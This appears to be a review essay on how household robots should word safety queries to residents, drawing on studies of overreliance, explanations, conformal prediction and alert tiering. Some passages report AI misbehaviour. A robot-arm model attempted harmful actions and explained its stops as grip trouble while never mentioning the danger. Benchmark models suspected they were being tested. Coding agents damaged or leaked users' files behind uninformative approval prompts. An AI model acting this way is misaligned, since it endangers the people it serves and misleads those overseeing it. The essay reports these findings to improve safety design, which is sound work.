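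People also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with danger. A developer may prefer another approach, and rejecting a plan before work starts disrupts little, whereas refusing a command halfway through a job stops work already under way. A better test would put the same dangerous step into a plan for some users and into a single request for others, then compare how often each group catches it. It would also include harmless steps to measure false refusals.

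A household robot could also present a plan: "I'll put the plates in the cupboard, this bottle beside the bleach and the newspapers in the recycling. Anything to change?" This is better than "May I put this away?" because it mentions the bleach, but people can still answer "no" without thinking.

### Accuracy

Most research on robots' questions measures how people feel about answering them. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, studied whether people answer correctly, which matters more for safety. People who are not supervising a robot may answer wrongly because they misunderstand its situation or its question. The researchers ran two experiments on what a robot should add to a question to prevent this. In one, a toy robot asked about the shapes of building blocks, and in the other, a mobile robot asked where it was. A hidden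 experimenter controlled each robot. The experiments tested adding a description of the robot's surroundings, its own guess, how uncertain the guess was, and information about the sensors behind it.

The same combination of additions produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and it did better than the combination that human-robot interaction specialists had predicted would be best. A manufacturer should therefore test its wording on people and count the errors, even if its designers are confident they know what works.

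For the spray bottle, the robot might say, "I'm at the sink. I think this is water, but I'm not sure, because there's no label." Unlike the blocks in the experiments, which anyone could see, descaler can't be told from water by looking. If the resident has forgotten what is in the bottle, better wording won't help. Stating a guess also invites the resident to agree with it, so some designs make people answer before they see the guess.

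A robot can ask for a fact while the resident still has it in mind. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person wears smart glasses that share their view with a household robot. When the person uses an object, the robot checks what it doesn't yet know about the object and asks, for instance, whose cup this is or where it usually goes. Eighteen people tidied objects in a simulated home under three arrangements: they taught the robot on their own initiative, the robot asked questions afterwards, or it asked during the task.

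Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions. When the robot asked the questions, people reported less effort in keeping track of what it still needed to learn. When it asked during the task, they also had less need to reconstruct what they had been doing, though some found the questions interrupted them. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked questions during the task first. Hu and colleagues were studying the burden of teaching, and nothing in the task was dangerous, but their design suggests asking about the spray bottle while the resident is filling it at the sink. If the robot asks weeks later, when it finds the bottle on the worktop, the resident may not remember the answer. The drawback of asking earlier is that it requires a camera that films the resident's daily life.

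### Preference

Whether people want a robot to list the options depends on how many there are. Williams and Scheutz, in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, asked 30 people online to imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug when there was more than one. With two mugs, 70% wanted the robot to name both, but with three, only 20% wanted a list and the rest preferred "Which mug would you like?" Marge and Rudnicky had earlier found that people like robots to list options, and Williams and Scheutz conclude that robots should do so only when there are two. By that standard, the four-way choice in the table is too long, and a robot with four candidates should ask the open question.

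Yet when *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open questions with yes/no questions, all 20 participants preferred yes/no. They looked at a picture of an object that a robot was searching for and answered questions about it. The median answer took 2.69 seconds with yes/no buttons and 9.25 seconds with typing. Some of that difference is time spent typing, so yes/no questions would save less time for a resident who speaks to a robot. The participants were also choosing the "more comfortable" way of answering, and they had the picture in front of them throughout.

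The robot asks questions to narrow its search, not to get permission. Its software compares the objects that could still be the target, finds a feature that some have and others lack, and asks about it, for example whether there is a TV on top of the dresser. Either answer rules out some candidates. In simulated homes, this robot reached the right object in 23.7% of attempts, compared with 17.5% for a robot that gathered candidates the same way but asked open questions about each.

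But short answers leave less room for error. When Kwon and colleagues reversed 20% of the simulated user's answers, success with yes/no questions fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. Corrupting the same share of open answers reduced success only from 17.5% to 16.9%, because a longer reply contained other facts that were still right. One wrong yes or no can eliminate the correct object, and the system cannot restore it. Replacing 20% of yes/no answers with "I don't know" reduced success less, to 21.2%.

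The questions people find easy may also differ from those that make them think. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon asked three types of question. In a *label query*, it showed a movement and asked whether it was right ("Can I pour cereal like this?"). In a *demonstration query*, it asked the person to show how to do the task from a new starting position. In a *feature query*, it asked about one aspect of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

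| Query type | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest to answer | Average answer time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 3.3 seconds |
| Demonstration | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 24.1 seconds |
| Feature | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in smartness were statistically significant, but those in ease were not. Some participants misunderstood the feature queries. Excluding those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. One participant found the feature query harder because it "actually made me think", whereas the label query was an obvious yes or no. A designer who took this as a complaint and chose the easier label query would remove the thinking that a safety query needs.

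One remark is weak evidence, and each type of query was used in only one task, so pouring a drink may just be more interesting than pouring cereal. Cakmak and Thomaz also didn't measure whether people gave better answers to feature queries. Fifteen of the 18 people answered them with a plain yes or no.

In their other experiment, twelve people took the role of learner. They watched videos of unfamiliar tasks and asked an experimenter an average of 41 questions each about them. Of these questions, 82% were about features and 81% took a yes/no form. People also touched objects, pointed or acted out what they meant in 62% of their questions. A robot could do the same by holding the bottle next to the bleach while it asks, which would show the resident what "away" means.

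Even a question format that people like becomes tiring when repeated many times. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, covering every pair of settings took 153 comparisons, and the researchers stopped that part at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue.

### How a robot can choose which options to offer

To offer a choice, a robot needs a short list that probably contains the right answer. The best-known method comes from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, who call their system KnowNo. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

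1. A language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns each letter a probability. These figures need not be accurate.
3. Beforehand, the developers run both steps on a set of example situations, typically 400, for which they know the right answer. For each one they record the shortfall, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
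4. They sort the shortfalls and choose a cutoff. To include the right answer at least 85% of the time with 400 examples, the basic method takes the 341st smallest shortfall. If that is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

The method works because a new situation from the same source as the examples is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Its shortfall therefore ranks in the first 341 of 401 places about 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues adjust the cutoff so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets developers might collect.

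Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to storing the spray bottle under the sink, 0.25 to putting it with the plant food, 0.12 to leaving it on the worktop, 0.05 to an unlisted option and 0.03 to emptying it. With a cutoff of 0.2, the robot asks, "Under the sink, or with the plant food?" The question leaves out the cautious choice of leaving the bottle where it is.

Conformal prediction guarantees only that the right option is usually in the set. Ren and colleagues extend this to a guarantee that the robot does the right thing by assuming that the person picks the right option whenever it is in the set and stops the robot when it is not. Their proof holds "under the assumption of accurate human help". They list this assumption among the limitations and suggest modelling human error in future work.

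Their own results show how much depends on it. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials, and 87% of its plans were right. When it never asked and always took its own top choice, 62% were right. Now suppose that each question offers two options, one of them right, and that the person picks at random. Half of the 67% would then go wrong, leaving about 54% of plans right, so the robot would do worse than if it had never asked. (The estimate is rough, because some tasks had more than one acceptable answer.)

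The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If 3% of a robot's decisions involve a hazard, the robot can meet a 97% target while getting every hazardous decision wrong. The guarantee also requires the example situations to resemble those in the home, and 400 examples from other people's kitchens may not include one where descaler is kept in a spray bottle.

More recent systems improve other parts of the method. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model with conformal prediction in mind, which makes the sets smaller, so the robot asks for help less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever option the person picks. Its software samples ten possible movements, predicts and describes the result of each, and has a model choose among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an extra option.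 If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm.

This separates not knowing what the person wants from not being able to do it, and a resident can hardly approve a request for physical correction by reflex. But the questions are still just as easy to answer carelessly. After each answer, the software replaces the original instruction with a summary of the reply and checks its options again, so a careless reply becomes the new instruction. Yuan and colleagues also count a question as a single step of human effort, reasoning that answering is easier than moving the arm. That is a fair way to compare effort, but a system that treats questions as little effort will tend to ask a lot of them.

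### When a content question goes wrong

A list may leave out the true answer. If the robot asks "Is this water or glass cleaner?" about a bottle of descaler, a resident in a hurry may pick glass cleaner as the closest match. KnowNo includes option E for this case, but Ren and colleagues convert the set of options into an ordinary spoken question, and the extra option helps only if the resident hears it, so every spoken list should include "or something else?" Missing answers can be a large problem. In the simulated searches by Kwon and colleagues, 69% of failures occurred because the robot had never found the right object, so no question about its candidates could have identified it.

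Residents can also turn a choice into a reflex by always taking the first option. If the robot lists its favourite first, they will only repeat its guess, and asking will have changed nothing. Shuffling the order prevents this and lets the manufacturer test engagement without planting hazards. With two options in random order, a resident who listens should pick the first about half the time. One who picks it in 18 or more of 20 queries is almost certainly not listening, since chance would produce that about once in 5,000 cases. The test can miss other kinds of inattention, such as always naming the more familiar liquid. Language models can also be biased by an option's position. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was biased towards options D and E and against A and B, which made the robot ask for help more often.

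A resident who doesn't know the answer may guess, since an open question seems to call for a reply. "Water, I think" is much weaker evidence than "water, I filled it this morning", and software that stores both as "water" loses the difference. Cakmak and Thomaz saw a similar loss with yes/no answers. One participant told Simon "yes" and explained only in the questionnaire that the answer applied to a full box of cereal. Designers should let people say "I don't know" or "it depends", and the robot should then leave the bottle where it is. Simulations by Kwon and colleagues support this, since admitted ignorance did less harm in them than wrong answers.

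In *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2013), three-year-olds tended to say "yes" in nearly every condition, while four-year-olds tended to say "no" about unfamiliar objects when the interviewer appeared on video. A robot that asks yes-or-no questions of whoever is nearest could get an answer from a young child that reflects the child's age more than the object it asked about.

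The wording of a choice can also imply that a harmful act is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, had 60 people read about a robot with some ethical training that stood in front of two important laboratory computers. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it would be permissible for the robot to destroy one of them, and whether the robot would consider it permissible. Then 31 participants imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether to destroy the left or the right one. The other 29 imagined the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

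Participants who read about destruction shifted further towards thinking that the robot would find it permissible, and towards finding it permissible themselves. Jackson and Williams report the strength of the evidence as a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. It was about 9,400 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 107 for their own.

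The experiment leaves some doubt about what caused the shift. The two groups imagined giving different commands as well as hearing different questions, so imagining ordering the destruction may account for part of it. A third group that imagined giving the order but heard no question would settle this. Participants may also have concluded that the computers weren't important, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. Participants also read a description instead of interacting with a robot.

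Even so, a question that offers two options can imply that both are safe. "Should I put this beside the bleach or beside the drain cleaner?" suggests that the robot has checked both places and that either will do. In an example from Ren and colleagues, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. If the robot asks "The metal bowl or the plastic bowl?", a resident may reasonably assume that either can go in. The wording people prefer adds to the risk. In Williams and Scheutz's study, 80% of participants preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?", and the preferred wording also makes the robot sound more willing.

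Jackson and Williams plan to test replies such as "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?", along with refusals and rebukes. The rephrased question no longer implies consent, but it again asks for permission, and "yes" is the easy answer. A robot can avoid both problems by removing unsafe actions before it lists options, or by offering facts instead of actions as the options. For example, it can ask "Is this water or descaler?" without proposing an action. If the answer is descaler, the robot can keep the bottle away from the bleach without needing permission.

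## Explaining the hazard the robot suspects

A resident who hears "What is in this bottle?" may not realise that a wrong answer could be dangerous, and may say "water, I think" about a bottle that someone else filled. The robot can explain that it is asking because it was about to store the bottle beside the bleach, and the wrong liquid there could produce toxic gas. In experiments with AI advice, explanations have sometimes made people more willing to accept wrong answers, although designers often expect them to make people more careful. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the explanation gives people something they can easily check.

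### What a hazard explanation contains

Researchers who test robot safety already break hazards into parts. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, links each cause of harm to a robot action, the objects involved and the property that decides whether the action is dangerous. It also grades the hazard's severity. For the spray bottle, the action is storing it beside the bleach and the deciding property is its contents. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) divides a robot's safety reasoning into identifying hazards, assessing the risk, reducing it and reporting it.

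A query to a resident also has to cover what the robot doesn't know and what the resident can do to find out. For the spray bottle, the full explanation might go like this:

| Part | What the robot says |
| --- | --- |
| What it saw | "This spray bottle has no label." |
| What it does not know | "I can't tell what's in it." |
| What could go wrong | "I was going to put it beside the bleach. If it holds descaler and leaks, the two could make a poisonous gas." |
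| How bad and how reversible that is | "The gas could seriously harm someone, and I couldn't undo that." |
| What the resident can check | "Did you fill it, or is anything written on the bottom?" |

When the robot says what it saw, the resident can correct it, for example by telling it that the label is on the other side. It explains the chemistry of the bleach because the resident may not know it. Stating the severity helps the resident judge how much trouble a check is worth.

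The suggested check is the easiest part to leave out, but it may be the most useful. It also has to be safe, because a robot that suggests sniffing an unknown liquid, or pouring some out to see what happens, adds another hazard.

### Explaining the danger or defending the plan

The robot could also explain the same proposal by saying, "I'd like to put this under the sink, because it's a spray bottle and that's where you keep your cleaning products." All of that may be true, but it is a *justification* because it gives the resident reasons to say yes, rather than reasons to hesitate, as a *hazard explanation* would.

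Most experiments on AI advice have tested explanations that support the AI's answer, so poor results from those experiments don't automatically apply to a robot that explains why its own plan might be dangerous. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls reasons why an AI's answer might be wrong "counter-explanations" and cites earlier studies in which they reduced overreliance compared with supporting explanations.

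Explaining a hazard also biases the resident toward refusing. If 3% of the proposals a robot asks about are hazardous and it explains the danger every time, 97 of every 100 explanations describe harm that would not have happened. A resident may then refuse harmless proposals or stop believing the explanations. The robot can help a little by saying what would make the plan safe, such as "If it's only water, under the sink is fine."

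### Why the experiments disagree

The best-known negative result comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Two tasks involved judging whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative, and the third used logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions), so people had no reason simply to copy it.

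Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a sentence or two arguing for a logic answer. The explanations didn't improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's choice. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations led people to accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

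The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's choice improved people's accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, and that people who saw them learned to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried something closer to a hazard explanation. When the AI was less confident than usual, the screen showed evidence for its second most likely answer as well as for its choice. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. The researchers think that seeing both sides may have made people suspicious without helping them find the right answer. The same could happen to a resident if the robot says that a bottle might be dangerous but offers no way to find out what is in it.

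Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a different result with mazes. In five studies, a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong, so anyone who traced the route could catch the mistake.

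In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route had no clear effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in mazes of 50 by 50, they did so less often. When the researchers described the route in words instead ("left, left, up, right, down"), people relied on the AI as much as they did with no explanation. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

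Among 114 people working on the largest mazes, overreliance was also lower when each correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus rather than a one-cent one.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In its simplest form, the account predicts that a resident will check a proposal when

p × L > c

where p is how likely the resident thinks it is that the proposal is hazardous, L is the harm that a check would prevent, and c is what the check costs them, in the same units as L. Mentioning poisonous gas raises the resident's estimate of L. Saying exactly where to look lowers c. A justification such as "that's where you keep your cleaning products" lowers their estimate of p, which makes them less likely to check.

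In the earlier example, a resident spent about 11 minutes on 20-second checks for every hazard found. An explanation that cuts each check to five seconds would reduce this to less than three minutes.

This account would explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. A person has to read a beer review to tell whether the highlighted words are typical of it, and by then they have done the task. Tracing a route through a large maze takes far less effort than finding one. The route described in words failed because people had to work through it step by step, which made it harder to check.

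In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue from earlier research that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't do this. They sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation made checking possible. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had also worked. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

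A later experiment seems at first to contradict the maze studies, where explanations helped only when the task was hard. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, with help from an AI that was right about 74% of the time. About half of them also saw highlights showing which words had counted for and against the AI's answer. On easy biographies, the highlights made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people who saw highlights accepted wrong answers slightly more often.

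"Hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze is laborious, but it has one clear answer that anyone can confirm. Zhang and colleagues called a biography hard if people disagreed about it when they worked without the AI, which suggests that the text didn't make the answer clear. Highlighting words can't add information that the text lacks. Their evidence is fairly modest, because the interaction between difficulty and explanations was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy. Even on easy biographies, people accepted more wrong answers with the AI's help than they would have chosen alone, with or without an explanation.

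Together, the studies suggest that an explanation helps when the person has access to the deciding fact and the explanation makes that fact much easier to find.

Some household hazards meet both conditions, such as the lamp whose cord may have caught on a glass pitcher. If the robot asks, "May I move the lamp?", the resident would have to search the whole table for a problem. A glance is enough if the robot instead says, "The cord may be caught on the pitcher. Can you see it from there?" The checking-cost account predicts that this explanation will raise the catch rate. It should also cause few false refusals, because a resident who sees that the cord is free can say so.

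The spray bottle is a harder case, because a resident who didn't fill it can't tell what's inside by looking. The explanation still helps anyone who remembers filling it, since they learn why their memory matters. For everyone else, it makes the decision seem more serious without making the contents easier to check. Some will refuse just to be safe, and others will guess. The robot should therefore end by offering an option that doesn't depend on knowing the answer, such as "If you're not sure, I'll leave it on the worktop."

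More than one person may answer the robot's queries, and one person's habits may influence another's. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn from one another whether to check an AI's work. Overreliance rose and checking collapsed when they could see others using the work unchecked, but nearly everyone came to check when they could see others checking. Making checks easier did not by itself reduce the losses. The simulation had no human participants, but it gives a reason to worry that a child who watches a parent say yes to the robot all day may learn to do the same.

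### Fluent explanations of wrong guesses

The researchers designed the maze studies so that every wrong answer came with an explanation that revealed the error. A household robot's explanations won't necessarily reveal its errors. If the robot has mistaken a bottle of descaler for plant water, a language model can produce a sensible-sounding reason for the mistake, such as "It's next to the watering can, so it's probably for the plants."

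*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, highlights a large 2025 experiment with language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People overrelied less when answers cited sources or when incorrect explanations contained inconsistencies, both of which give people something to check. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations helped most when the model was confident and correct, the case in which a safety query least needs them.

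The most detailed recent study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), measured whether a model's reasoning helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates judged the model's answers to competition maths problems, sometimes with its working and sometimes without. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The working gave them no visible advantage, though with so few students the difference may be due to chance.

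For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used other language models as judges, after checking that their verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. Among the seven models they compared, the most accurate tended to produce the reasoning that was least helpful for spotting errors. Developers often train a model on examples of which of two responses people prefer. In one small model, this training reduced how often the judges caught wrong answers that looked right without the working, from about 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues think that preference training makes all of a model's reasoning more fluent, which removes the clumsiness that used to reveal errors.

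Adding information from outside the reasoning helped, but rewriting the reasoning in a different style didn't. For maths, the researchers had the model compare its answer with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check. A robot could similarly look at the bottle from another angle, or check whether it has seen anyone water the plants with the bottle, and then report any conflict: "It's next to the watering can, but last week I saw it in the bathroom." That gives the resident a reason to doubt the guess, which a smoother sentence about the watering can would not do.

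### Explanations that leave out the real hazard

A robot can accurately explain why it stopped and still fail to mention the hazard. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), an AI model controlled a low-cost robot arm in 15 trials where carrying out the request could cause harm. The hazards involved vitamins, a knife, and a cat near chocolate. The robot attempted the harmful action every time and completed it in four trials. In the other eleven, it gave up and said it had trouble handling the object, without ever citing the danger as a reason.

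The model also wrote notes as it worked. Of 464 calls to the model, 95% produced notes that mentioned grasping, while three (0.6%) produced notes that mentioned the harm. Nearly all of its cautious remarks concerned the arm's motion, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging a blade. If a manufacturer turned such notes into explanations, the resident would hear about the robot's grip but not about the cat.

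Yet the same model declined when a separate check asked it about safety. Designers should not assume that a robot's running commentary contains its reasons for concern. It is better to ask the model separately, before each query, what harm the planned action could do and what fact would settle the matter. Even that may not be enough. In one example from *Look Before You Jump In*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised a household risk but did not act safely when it controlled the robot. Another benchmark, *SayDo* (2026), tests whether models speak up at all. In each of its eleven tasks, set in a laboratory and a family kitchen, something in the scene makes an otherwise harmless instruction dangerous, and the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so the researchers placed the hazards within longer shifts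 of ordinary work.

When a coding agent's query describes an action but not its effect, the user may approve something harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked users' files, or had flaws that would let them do so. In 31 of the reports, part of the cause was an approval prompt that didn't tell the user what the command would do. For example, an agent may ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the file contains. Conversely, OpenAI's agent Codex asked for approval of a long script that only changed one word in one file.

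The figure of 31 out of 290 doesn't measure how common uninformative prompts are. Users seldom report a prompt they didn't understand if nothing bad followed, and in another 80 or so reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems, 15 of which ask for approval while they work. The barest prompts, including the default in the agent Manus, contain little more than "Allow this action?" Others show the text of the command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most people can't. A few explain why an action is risky. The most informative displays show exactly what will change in a file or summarise a whole plan, but they are usually limited to file edits and plans, and most prompts concern single commands. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation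 and did not test how well people judge each type of prompt.

"May I put this away?" gives the user about as little information as "Allow this action?" Zhong and colleagues propose that software should show users which files have changed and let them undo the changes, and should ask beforehand only about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password. A robot can't undo a chemical reaction, but it can say where things will end up. "This bottle will be next to the bleach" takes no longer to say than "May I put this away?" and includes the fact the user needs to judge the risk.

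### Stated confidence

A robot might try to save time by stating its confidence as a number, such as "I'm 90% sure this is water." This can be useful if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that the robot is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. In the review tasks that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the half of the items where it was less confident. It was wrong on 28% of those items and 4% of the others.

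Those figures, though, came after the researchers corrected the model's poorly calibrated confidence scores using reviews for which they knew the right answers. To do the same, a manufacturer would need a collection of unlabelled household bottles with known contents, and bottles in one home may differ from those in another. Zhu and colleagues also found that matching a model's wording to its confidence didn't help their judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

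Even a well-calibrated number can mislead, because it gives the probability that the robot is right, while the resident has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the robot is 90% sure that the bottle holds water, there is a one in ten chance that it holds something else. That is reason enough to keep the bottle away from the bleach, but a resident who is busy stirring a sauce may hear "90% sure" as permission to go ahead. Saying "I don't know what's in it" would be less precise but probably safer.

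### How much to say aloud

The full spray-bottle explanation in the table is 56 words, which takes about 22 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, a long time to listen over an extractor fan. A listener can't skim speech or glance back at the important part. If the robot starts with the missing label, the resident may stop listening before it mentions the bleach.

Lengthening an explanation can also do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them any better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

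One response is to leave out part of the explanation, which two experiments have tested on screens. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The idea was that a partial explanation would make people think, because they would have to work out the rest.

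Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait that psychologists call *need for cognition*, benefited more from explanations than others did. For safety queries, this is a drawback, since a household can't choose its residents by how much they enjoy puzzles. (Making people think before they accept a suggestion is a broader strategy, which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared directly with explanations.)

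In a kitchen, a resident who hears only that the bottle will go beside the bleach can't work out that acid and bleach produce toxic gas unless they already know it, whereas people looking at a network can work out a missing stretch of path from what they see. If a robot has to leave something out, it should omit what the resident can see, such as the missing label, and keep the explanation of the chemical reaction.

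The robot could use a shorter version, such as "I can't tell what's in this bottle, and I was about to put it beside the bleach. Do you know what it is?" That takes about nine seconds to say. It doesn't mention the gas, so the robot should add "Some liquids make poisonous gas with bleach" if the resident hesitates, asks why or says they don't know. The robot could also put the full explanation on a phone or tablet for anyone who wants it.

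A robot may need fewer words if it holds the bottle next to the bleach while it asks. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) tested explanations of diagrams that represent how probabilities depend on one another. Words and animation together worked better than words alone for one type of question and better than animation alone for another. These diagrams have little in common with kitchens, but the result gives some support to combining speech with gesture.

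*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) shows participants domestic robots that look more or less human and asks what explanation they would expect after various chores. The answers may help designers choose a robot's wording, but a robot has to explain a hazard before it acts, and the explanations people expect may not be the ones that help them catch a mistake. No published experiment is known to have measured whether a household robot's hazard explanations affect how often people catch mistakes. A useful experiment would compare people who are given only the reason for the robot's concern with people who are also given something to check.

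## Levels of urgency and batches of low-stakes queries

A robot's explanation of a possible problem with a spray bottle is worth nine seconds of a resident's time, but a query about the mugs is not, and a resident who has to listen to both will soon ignore both. A robot can reduce this problem by raising urgent queries at once and saving trivial ones for later. Hospitals have sorted drug warnings into levels for more than twenty years, and their experience shows how sorting helps and how it fails.

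### Three levels

A query's *urgency* is how soon someone could be harmed if the robot stopped where it was and nobody stepped in. Urgency is separate from *severity* (how bad the harm would be), *reversibility* (whether anyone could undo it) and the robot's *uncertainty* (how unsure it is of the facts). Oil smoking in a pan is urgent because it can catch fire within minutes even if the robot does nothing. The unlabelled spray bottle could cause equally serious harm, but it is less urgent because it is unlikely to hurt anyone while it stands on the worktop. The robot may have no idea where the mugs go, but that question isn't urgent because nobody's safety depends on the answer.

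| | Smoking pan | Spray bottle | Mugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time until harm if the robot waits | Minutes | No harm expected | No harm expected |
| Worst likely result | A fire | Poisonous gas | A mug on the wrong shelf |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | No | Yes |
| Robot's uncertainty | Low | High | High |
| Level | Interrupt now | Ask before this step | Ask later, in a batch |

The bottle and the mugs can both wait, but they differ in what happens if the robot guesses wrong. If a matter can't wait, the robot should interrupt. If it can wait but a wrong guess could do lasting harm, the robot should ask before acting on that guess. It can batch all other questions.

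Uncertainty helps determine whether the robot has anything to ask, but it is a poor guide to how urgent the query is. A robot that ranked its queries by uncertainty would ask about the mugs before mentioning the pan.

The level of urgency can also change while the robot waits for an answer. If a toddler reaches for the spray bottle, harm may be only seconds away, and the robot should speak up or move the bottle out of reach without waiting to learn what is in it.

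### What the robot does while it waits

An urgent query shouldn't delay a precaution that is safe in itself. The robot can turn off the hob and call out, "The oil is smoking. I've turned off the hob. Please come and look." If the smoke is only steam, the resident has lost a minute of cooking. The robot shouldn't carry the pan or pour water on it, since either could spread burning oil. If nobody comes, it should call out again more loudly, then phone the resident and any other contact the household has chosen. The household needs to decide beforehand when the robot may call the emergency services.

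The robot can leave the spray bottle on the worktop, get on with the plates and ask about the bottle once the resident is free. If the resident doesn't answer, the bottle stays where it is.

Some systems treat silence as approval. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. When a doctor gives a reason for ignoring certain warnings, the software sends the prescription to a pharmacist if one is online. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the prescription goes through. In 2024 the time limit ran out for 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist, and the hospital issued 221 of those 295. A clinic with patients waiting may need a rule like that, but a household loses very little if its robot leaves a bottle on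 the worktop overnight while it waits for an answer.

The robot can put the mugs on any shelf the resident can reach and add the question of where they belong to the evening's list. If nobody looks at the list, it can keep using that shelf.

### Severity levels for drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, hospital software compares it with the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them could interact badly. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known comparison of alerts shown with and without severity levels. It examined 71,350 alerts from two American teaching hospitals that used the same checking service. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity, and its software did not let doctors proceed past the most severe ones. The other hospital displayed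 all alerts the same way.

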